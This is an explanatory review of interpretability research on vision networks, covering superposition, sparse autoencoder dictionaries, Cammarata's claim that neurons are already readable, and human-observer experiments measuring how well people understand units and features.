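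Several things could produce such a unit. The network may have a clean direction for cats and another for cars that don't line up with its units, as in the rotated layer. It may have more features than units, so that some features have to share units. Or cat faces and car fronts may have something in common that people have missed. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about its cause. Superposition was the leading hypothesis for about five years.

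### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be negative, and has to keep track of cat faces, car fronts and flowers. It can't give each its own unit. But it can give each its own direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

- cat face: (0.5, 0.87)
- car front: (0.5, −0.87)
- flower: (−1, 0)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

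| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are perfect. For the cat, the dot products with the other two directions are both −0.5, and the non-linear step removes them. If the picture contains both a cat and a car, their readings drop to half, and if all three features are present, the activations cancel and all the readings are zero. This method therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images and they seldom occur together. Larger layers can represent more features because, in hundreds of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so each feature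 interferes only slightly with the others.

If real networks work like this, studying their individual units would be misleading. The top images of unit 1 show cats and cars, but only by accident. If the directions for cats and flowers were swapped, the network would work just as well, but unit 1 would pair flowers with cars. We therefore couldn't infer how the network relates two things from the fact that a unit responds to both. Switching the unit off to learn its function would damage all three features at once. Rotating the axes wouldn't help either, because two perpendicular axes can't line up with three directions. An interpreter would first have to recover the three directions, and SAEs are designed to find more directions than there are units.

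### Do dictionaries do better?

Early results with SAEs were encouraging. The first project on InceptionV1 had found units in the early layers that respond to curves at particular angles, but it found none for some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to those layers and found curve detectors for some of the missing angles. The SAEs also split some polysemantic units into elements that respond to a narrower range of inputs. The curve detectors are better evidence than the splits, because researchers could tell from the gaps which detectors to look for before they applied the SAEs.

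*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) reports the most direct comparison with human observers. The researchers took 80 units from each of two older convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired every unit with a dictionary element. For each unit, they fitted a dictionary of ten elements to the layer's activations on the unit's 300 top images, then picked the element that was most often the strongest. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of elements, as an SAE does, but allows no negative numbers. They preferred it because activations in these layers can't be negative and SAEs are sensitive to their settings.

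Participants saw two new images between two sets of nine. The set on the right strongly activated a unit or dictionary element, and the set on the left contrasted with it. Participants had to pick the new image that shared the pattern on the right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each person completed 40 trials, with either units only or dictionary elements only, and did not have to name the patterns.

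In the first experiment, people could solve the task an easier way, without noticing the pattern. If all the contrasting images were monkeys, they could pick whichever new image wasn't a monkey. So for the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same or closely related categories.

| Network | Contrasting images | Units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
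| ResNet50 | any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | matched category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | matched category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did better with dictionary elements than with units in every comparison, and the gap on ResNet50 nearly doubled once the shortcut was mostly removed. If we assume that participants either saw the pattern or guessed, they saw it in about 70% of the trials with ResNet50's dictionary elements and 52% of those with its units. Elements from deeper layers were easier to recognise (the correlation with depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), while for units the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The elements also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did, so participants weren't simply recognising tidy patterns that don't affect those decisions.

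Colin and colleagues also measured how far each element was spread over the units of its layer. For an element d in a layer of p units, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. It is 1 for a single unit and 0 for an even spread over all of them. The "striped" direction (1, 1, 0) in the three-unit layer would score 0.43. The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which sounds halfway to a single unit but isn't. In a layer of 512 units, 0.40 is the score of an element spread evenly over about 195 of them.

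The score can't confirm the researchers' inference that ResNet50 has more superposition than VGG16, because the rotated layer also spread cats and cars over two units, even though it had enough units for both. It does show that the recognisable directions in these networks are far from aligned with single units. This also affects comparisons between models, since the two networks are about equally interpretable when judged by units, but ResNet50 is more interpretable when judged by dictionary elements.

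This is limited evidence about SAEs, because Colin and colleagues fitted each dictionary to the top images of one unit. They tested whether splitting up a unit's responses makes them easier to recognise, not whether a dictionary for a whole layer would be any good. They also report that inspecting the trials suggested the matched categories had only partly removed the shortcut.

### Annotations and untrained dictionaries

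Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested real SAEs fitted to the embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the images on which an element is active with the images that people had already labelled as having some attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, so the test used no observers. They measured the overlap with the F₁ score, which is twice the number of images that belong to both groups, divided by the sum of the two groups' sizes.

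SAEs often split one concept over several elements, so Klotz and colleagues let a small coalition of elements represent an attribute, and count the coalition as active if any member is. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies, and one element is active on 50 of them and nothing else. Its F₁ is 100/150 = 0.67. A second element is active on 40 of the other 50 and on ten birds without striped bellies. Together they are active on 100 images, 90 of them correct, which raises F₁ to 180/200 = 0.90. This works when the elements cover different kinds of striped belly. It wouldn't work if one element represented "stripes" and another "belly", because a coalition that is active for either would be less specific than each element alone.

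A large dictionary will contain some good matches by luck. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE of the same size with random, untrained weights. They also constructed pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid belly and then a striped one. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the elements matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. This version of the red-sports-car test can run on thousands of images, and it can expose an element that matched an attribute only because the two usually occur together.

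Of the measures Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only their matching score and their image-pair score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This raises doubts about earlier work, much of which relied on measures such as sparsity and reconstruction error. Larger dictionaries score better on matching the annotations, but their matched elements tend to respond less well to the controlled changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

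In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) judged explanations of SAE elements by how well they predict the elements' activations. They fitted SAEs to patch embeddings from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image collections. A captioning model described every patch. A language model then received the captions and activations for five of an element's top images and proposed an explanation. Given only that explanation and the captions, a language model had to predict the element's activation, from 0 to 10, on every patch of five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. They checked the procedure against people in a user study.

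The standard measures of SAE quality didn't correlate with this score or with each other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that an SAE is interpretable without a reference such as human labels. Their own score is also limited because it relies on captions. An element that responds to some quality of texture that captions leave out will score low even if a person could recognise it at once.

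Klotz and Chiaburu agree that sparsity and good reconstruction don't prove interpretability, but they disagree about how much a better measure can settle. Klotz and colleagues think annotations and image pairs are good enough to recommend as a default measure and to use for choosing a dictionary size. Chiaburu and colleagues think interpretability has several aspects that no single number covers. Their view fits better with Klotz's own finding that matching and controlled changes favour different dictionaries. Neither result contradicts Colin's, because people can find dictionary elements easier to recognise than units even when many elements of a particular SAE match nothing anyone would label.

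### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car unit famous and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study units directly, without untangling anything first. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

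Cammarata's main evidence is a modified version of InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the original's last layer, which looked like an effect of superposition. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the units seem even harder to interpret. He retrained InceptionV1 with the kinds of design changes introduced since 2014 to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the units in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

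This shouldn't have happened if a shortage of units had caused the tangle, because the number of units was the same. Cammarata then varied the number of units by training versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly readable. The small networks had coarser categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had units for specific cars. Superposition predicts that units in the small networks would instead combine cars with things that seldom appear alongside them.

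Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 units to ten and trained the network from scratch, and all ten units were readable. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two units responded to various kinds of circles.

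This test is weaker than it looks, because superposition works only for sparse features, and curves of some sort appear in almost every photograph. With features that common, the two-unit layer above would lose information too, and merging similar curves would make sense under any theory. The 300-fold range is better evidence, because any particular kind of car is absent from most images.

Cammarata also reinterprets the old examples. He argues that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape. According to Leiphone, the things that activate it include the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. Cammarata thinks earlier feature visualisations hid this because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the optimisation kept adding whiskers and fur. He adjusted the method to follow more closely how real images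 activate the unit, and also looked at what suppresses it.

It's easy to find a common property for any two things after the fact, so "V shape" would be a weak hypothesis if it explained only the unit's responses to cats and cars. It is much stronger because it also explains the responses to foxes and fireboats, which "cat face or car front" gives no reason to expect. The most informative test pictures would be a round-faced cat and a car with a flat, boxy front. If the unit responded to neither, that would rule out "cat face or car front".

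The other example is a circuit, a group of units and the connections between them. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog units in the next layer, and Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination. This was the only such circuit he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published a second. According to Leiphone, he traced and cut the connections and found that the "dog" units respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical, as cars and dogs both often are.

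Some units still respond to a strange assortment of things. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a unit comes to respond to things related to its original subject during training, and then to things related to those. In Leiphone's example, a unit first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round things, then to a dog standing in a flower field, and finally to broccoli. Cammarata saw this kind of spread even in the original InceptionV1, when he retrained it and followed the least readable units he could find.

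This answers the objection that the groupings are arbitrary, which was the most worrying part of superposition, but it is less useful for predicting the unit's responses. Someone who knows the history can see why rapeseed led to broccoli, but could hardly have predicted broccoli rather than lemons or tennis balls. Of the five abilities, recursive generalization may give us the ability to explain a feature without the ability to predict it.

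### Who decided that the units were readable

The 99–100% figure rests on the judgement of Cammarata and his team. According to Leiphone, they looked at images synthesised with the improved method and found a clear interpretation for nearly every unit. In Colin's study, by contrast, people with no stake in the answer had to choose the right picture, and a blind guess would be wrong half the time. Szegedy's random directions suggest that a motivated, skilled viewer can find a theme in many things. To rule this out, researchers would need to mix random directions in with the units and not tell the viewer which are which.

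Cammarata writes that the share of units with a single job depends on where one sets the thresholds and on what one counts as "one thing", and that he included a number because early readers felt lost without one. That is reasonable, but "readable" then needs some other basis, and a prediction test like the one Chiaburu and colleagues ran would provide one.

Cammarata's result is compatible with Colin's to some extent. Colin's participants had nine images per unit and about 15 seconds per trial, while Cammarata could study a unit for as long as he liked. The growing advantage of dictionary elements in deeper layers also fits his claim that old designs went wrong in their later layers. ResNet50 is harder to reconcile with his view. Its main innovation was shortcut connections that help deep networks learn, the sort of ordinary improvement he has in mind, yet its dictionary elements were less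 aligned with single units than those of VGG16, which has no such connections. One improvement may not be enough, or the units may be readable for an expert but still worse than dictionary elements.

The two sides disagree about SAEs. Leiphone reports that the SAE features Cammarata examined responded several times more broadly than the original units, and suggests that the SAE may have created the features people thought they had discovered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found narrower features in the same network. Untrained dictionaries like those Klotz and colleagues used could help, because any feature that also appears in an untrained SAE can't be credited to training.

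### Replies

The essay attracted much praise and some sharp criticism, mostly about what it implies for language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the main objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds Nanda's complaint that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

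Potts's objection seems too harsh for the vision half of the essay, which contains retrained networks and a specific new hypothesis about a famous unit. Hilton's objection is about much larger models, but part of it also applies to InceptionV1. Labeling every unit would not explain what the network computes. A person could correctly name each of several hundred units in a layer and still not know why the model called a particular husky a wolf, because that depends on how the units combine. Cammarata concedes part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of units matter. If they matter a lot, researchers will still need to study directions, whatever the cause of the cat-and-car unit.

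Most of the follow-up work has been on language models too. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable, and compares them with random directions. Sparse means that few neurons matter at a time. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of a group of neurons raised the prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 models with the same allowance for error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose about twentyfold.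 A person following one step of the computation therefore has more neurons to examine in the larger model, however easy each one is to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it, an approach that would be worth copying for vision. One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Nearly everything people have said about the cat-and-car unit concerns the pictures that activate it. If later layers use its activation in the same way for a cat as for a car, the network has probably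 learned the V shape. If they use it differently, the unit has two separate functions.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the choice of prompts on which researchers read the neurons also matters a great deal, because people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. For vision models, the prompts are the images in the probing set. Nobody would have thought of a V shape if the set had contained cats and cars but no foxes, flames or fireboats.

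## What experiments with human observers show

Since 2020, researchers have given people tasks with right answers rather than relying on a viewer's opinion that a feature is readable. Most of these experiments test whether people can predict how a feature will respond to an image they haven't seen.

### Picking the right picture

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the forced-choice test that most later experiments build on, including Colin's comparison of units with dictionary elements. In the original version, participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very weakly. They then choose which of two new photographs, taken from opposite ends of the unit's range, also activates it strongly. If the strong examples all contain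 stripes, for instance, participants can easily pick out a new photograph of a striped deckchair.

To test how useful feature visualisation is, the researchers used synthetic images as the examples in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. They had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but the ten participants did better with them, answering correctly 92% of the time compared with 82% for synthetic images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people, specialists in neural networks did no better than the other participants.

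Borowski and colleagues took the new photographs from the extremes to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. But telling a striped deckchair from a picture without stripes requires only a rough idea of the feature. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for a more precise understanding. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different spot. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should expect a patch over the eyes to lower the activation more than one over the ears.

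In the patch test, people scored about 67% with synthetic images from feature visualisation and about the same with photographs, even though a synthetic image can isolate a dog's eyes, which photographs nearly always show with the rest of its face. With no examples, they scored 60%, presumably because a patch over the main object usually matters more than one over the sky. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. By this measure, the usefulness of either kind of example was about seven percentage points in the patch test, compared with about 40 for photographs in the easier test.

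Visualisation methods have improved since then. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that beat others when 58 people rated how well the images matched words and photographs, and also in a version of the forced-choice test. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of generated images for 100 SAE elements without knowing which method had produced which set, and one method clearly scored highest. But rating how clear a theme looks doesn't test whether the unit responds to that theme in photographs.

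### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's feature visualisation was unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They started with a unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, and wired it into a circuit of six units. One of these distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during feature visualisation. This is easy because the optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time. When it detects a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of the feather unit. Otherwise, it passes on the activation of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The circuit therefore works as a feather detector on photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

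Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole layer, which let them shuffle all its visualisations or replace them with a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another of their methods needs no detector. Optimised images produce much larger activations than photographs do, so this method adds components that output zero until an activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

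Ordinary training gives a network no reason to develop a circuit like this. The manipulated networks are mainly a warning to auditors, who may have to inspect a model that someone else trained and had a motive to disguise. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If the visualisation for the category "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

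So even a network that nobody has manipulated processes visualisations differently from photographs through most of its layers. The visualisations must still have some connection with the units' normal behaviour, because Borowski's participants scored 82% with synthetic examples. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their check covers one visualisation method and the output units of one old network. It would be worth repeating on the improved method behind Cammarata's claim that nearly all units are readable, since he designed that method to follow real images more closely.

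Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which images activate a unit most and least guarantees almost nothing about its response to other images. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and someone knows exactly which images produce 0 and which produce 10. For any other image, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 5, which could still be wrong by as much as 5. This is because, for every function, there is another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between. The result holds even if the person knows that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way.

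The proof covers the worst case, and trained networks may be much more predictable. If they are, people who have seen a unit's top images should also be able to predict its response to less extreme ones.

### Away from the extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this as part of a comparison of nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The oldest and smallest was InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Two were versions of CLIP, trained on far more images than the others. The bigger and newer models seemed likely to be easier to interpret, because having more units reduces the need for features to share them, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The researchers used Borowski's test on 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses,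 of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs. People did not score higher on models that were more accurate or that made more human-like decisions.

For two of the models, ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it, the researchers made the new photographs less extreme but kept the same examples. In the mildest version, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

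One possible explanation is that the very top images and the ones just below them trigger two different behaviours of the unit, so examples of one can't prepare people for the other. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations decline smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit could respond to cats and to cars over the same range of activations. The reason hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a model does with ordinary images, since most of the photographs that a unit responds to are not among its top nine.

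### Replacing the observers

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost around $25,000. To avoid such costs, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a computer take the test. They used a model called DreamSim, which rates how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph q, let s₊(q) be its average similarity to the strong examples, s₋(q) its average similarity to the weak ones, and Δ(q) = s₊(q) − s₋(q). If q₁ is the correct choice and q₂ the other photograph, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

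p = σ(α[Δ(q₁) − Δ(q₂)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. For example, if q₁ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₂ has 0.35 and 0.5, the difference in brackets is 0.3 − (−0.15) = 0.45, so the correct choice is the more likely one. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

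The automated score correlated 0.98 with human scores across models and 0.80 across units, which is about as high as the noise in the human answers allows. The researchers also used it to choose the easiest and hardest units in two networks that nobody had tested yet, and 236 people found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, though they may also differ from narrow layers in other ways.

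A ResNet-50's score peaked after the first pass through the training data, then slowly declined as the network's accuracy improved. The network already scored well above chance before training, when its weights were random. A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, but it still gives similar activations to images with similar colours and textures, which is enough to match pictures by their looks. Szegedy's random directions raised the same problem. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose a newer automated score for units and SAE elements, in which a similarity model has to find the odd one out. This score depends on how alike a feature's top images look, so it would also be worth trying on untrained networks.

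### Passing the test by elimination

People can score above chance in Borowski's test without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000) and changing nothing else. These photographs contain next to no information about what activates the unit, so people who rely on them should be right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

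People can do this by ruling out whichever new photograph resembles the weak examples, a shortcut that Colin's earlier study had tried to block. Borowski's control could not reveal this shortcut because it removed the weak examples along with the strong ones. There were hints of it, though. Three of her participants said that the weak examples were important to their decisions, and the researchers wrote that they were often surprised that people had found the right image.

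Elimination helps more with some models than with others, which makes their scores hard to compare. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's score with uninformative examples, and the ranking reverses. But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. If we suppose that people either recognise the pattern or fall back on elimination, the share of trials in which they recognised it is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline):

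| Model | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

On this estimate the two models are practically tied, so the control experiment gives little reason to think that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. The result is also a good reason not to rank models by gaps of a few points in this test, and most gaps among the nine models were no bigger than that.

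Some earlier findings are more robust. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strong example and no weak ones, so people could not answer by elimination, and they still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (64%). The drop in scores for less extreme photographs is now harder to interpret. Some of it may have occurred because elimination stopped working, in which case people understood less in the easy version than their 80% score suggested.

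### Click where, describe what

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that had no wrong picture to eliminate. They also tested SAE elements instead of units, since people recognise dictionary elements more easily. They fitted an SAE to the last layer of each of six vision transformers, using ImageNet photographs. For each model and each of 559 varied photographs, they took the three elements that contributed most to classifying the photograph, which gave about 500 to 1,300 different elements per model. In a pilot, testing many features a few times each had given a more stable average than testing a few features many times.

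In both tasks, participants first see an explanation of an element, which consists of a synthetic image, nine top photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. In the *localizability* task they then see a new photograph and click where they expect the element to respond. In the *semanticity* task they write a short description of the element and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

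Scoring the clicks takes some care. Each click falls on a heatmap of the new photograph, and its raw score p is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked. But on a heatmap with one small hot spot, a pixel can be hotter than 70% of the others and still be cold. So the researchers also compute m, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the heatmap's average, and stretch the scale so that an average pixel always scores 0.5:

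- if p is at least m, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m)
- if p is below m, the score is 0.5 p/m

Here are the scores for the same clicks on a focused heatmap, where 80% of pixels are below average, and a diffuse one, where half are:

| The clicked pixel is hotter than | Focused heatmap (m = 0.8) | Diffuse heatmap (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of pixels | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 70% of pixels | 0.44 | 0.70 |
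| 40% of pixels | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but it is the score for clicking an average pixel. Random clicks score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.50 on the diffuse heatmap and 0.35 on the focused one. If this distorts the comparison between models, it puts those with focused features at a disadvantage.

A more serious problem is that people may do well on the click task by clicking on the main object, whatever the explanation shows. In the patch test, people scored 60% with no examples. The click task's instructions warn that the feature may not concern the main object, but the task also needs a control with uninformative examples, which Colin and colleagues ran only on the patch test.

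They score descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* measures how well the words fit the pictures. They take the nine photographs that activate the element most, crop each around the point of strongest activation, and use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the crops and the description. The scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions written for a different element average 0.19. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same element, measured with a language model's sentence embeddings.

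### Six models

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which means that their builders trained them on very large, general collections for use in many different tasks. All four are about the size of ViT-B. These are the median scores, with localizability out of 100:

| Model | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
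|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scores higher than every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Small differences in plausibility matter because the usable range is narrow. Mismatched descriptions score 0.19, and SigLIP exceeds that by only about three quarters as much as ViT-B does. Training with text doesn't seem to help much. Of the two models trained with text, CLIP does fairly well and SigLIP does badly, and the two models trained on images alone differ almost as much.

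People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though the model came last in localizability and agreement between descriptions, and second to last in plausibility. Its lead in confidence is small, but people should have been clearly less confident about a model with such poor scores. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a standard for interpretable representations. Anyone who judges features by how clear they seem could easily make the mistake of treating them that way.

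A correct description doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a user study to check their automated score. They showed 16 people images for two SAE elements, and most correctly identified the themes as branches and water. The participants then predicted how strongly each part of new images would activate the elements. Their predictions correlated with the real activations by only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individuals differed a lot. A language model that had seen only captions did better, at 0.66 and 0.88. Among the 14 images in the main comparison, those that were hard for people tended to be hard for the language model too (a correlation of 0.62), but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

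### What goes with readability

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the six models that could explain the differences. To measure how focused a model's features are, they applied the formula that their earlier study had used for dictionary elements to the heatmaps, so that 1 means all the heat is in one pixel and 0 means it is spread evenly. They also used data on which images people find similar. Coarse judgments compare very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones compare things that are nearly alike. These are the correlations with the three scores:

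| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused activations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Matches people's coarse similarity judgments | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Matches people's fine similarity judgments | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Relies on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
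| Accuracy at grouping parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the correlations in the first two rows are. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability depends on focused features and a human-like coarse organisation, and is unrelated to how capable a model is.

The first half of this is plausible. People can see what a feature responds to when it covers one small area, but when it is diffuse they have to guess what a large part of the picture has in common with other pictures. DINOv3 fits this explanation well. Its training includes the extra error term that repaired its patch maps, and it scores 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. Agreement between descriptions shows the same pattern, and its scoring doesn't use heatmaps. That makes it less likely that the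 result is partly circular, which would be a concern because the researchers compute both focus and the click scores from heatmaps.

This finding is harder to reconcile with the 2023 comparison, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people understand it. However, Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, and their test didn't require people to locate anything. Colin and colleagues compare averages for whole models, and six models can differ in many ways besides focus. They could get much better evidence from their data on almost 6,000 features by checking whether the more focused features *within* each model are also the more readable ones.

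The evidence on coarse similarity is weaker than the table suggests. Colin, Oliver and Serre give the figures for each model in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short version of the study, so readers can recompute the correlation with localizability. The 0.84 is an ordinary correlation, although it is reported as a rank correlation in the longer paper. The rank correlation is 0.77, and a second set of coarse judgments gave 0.71, but neither is significant.

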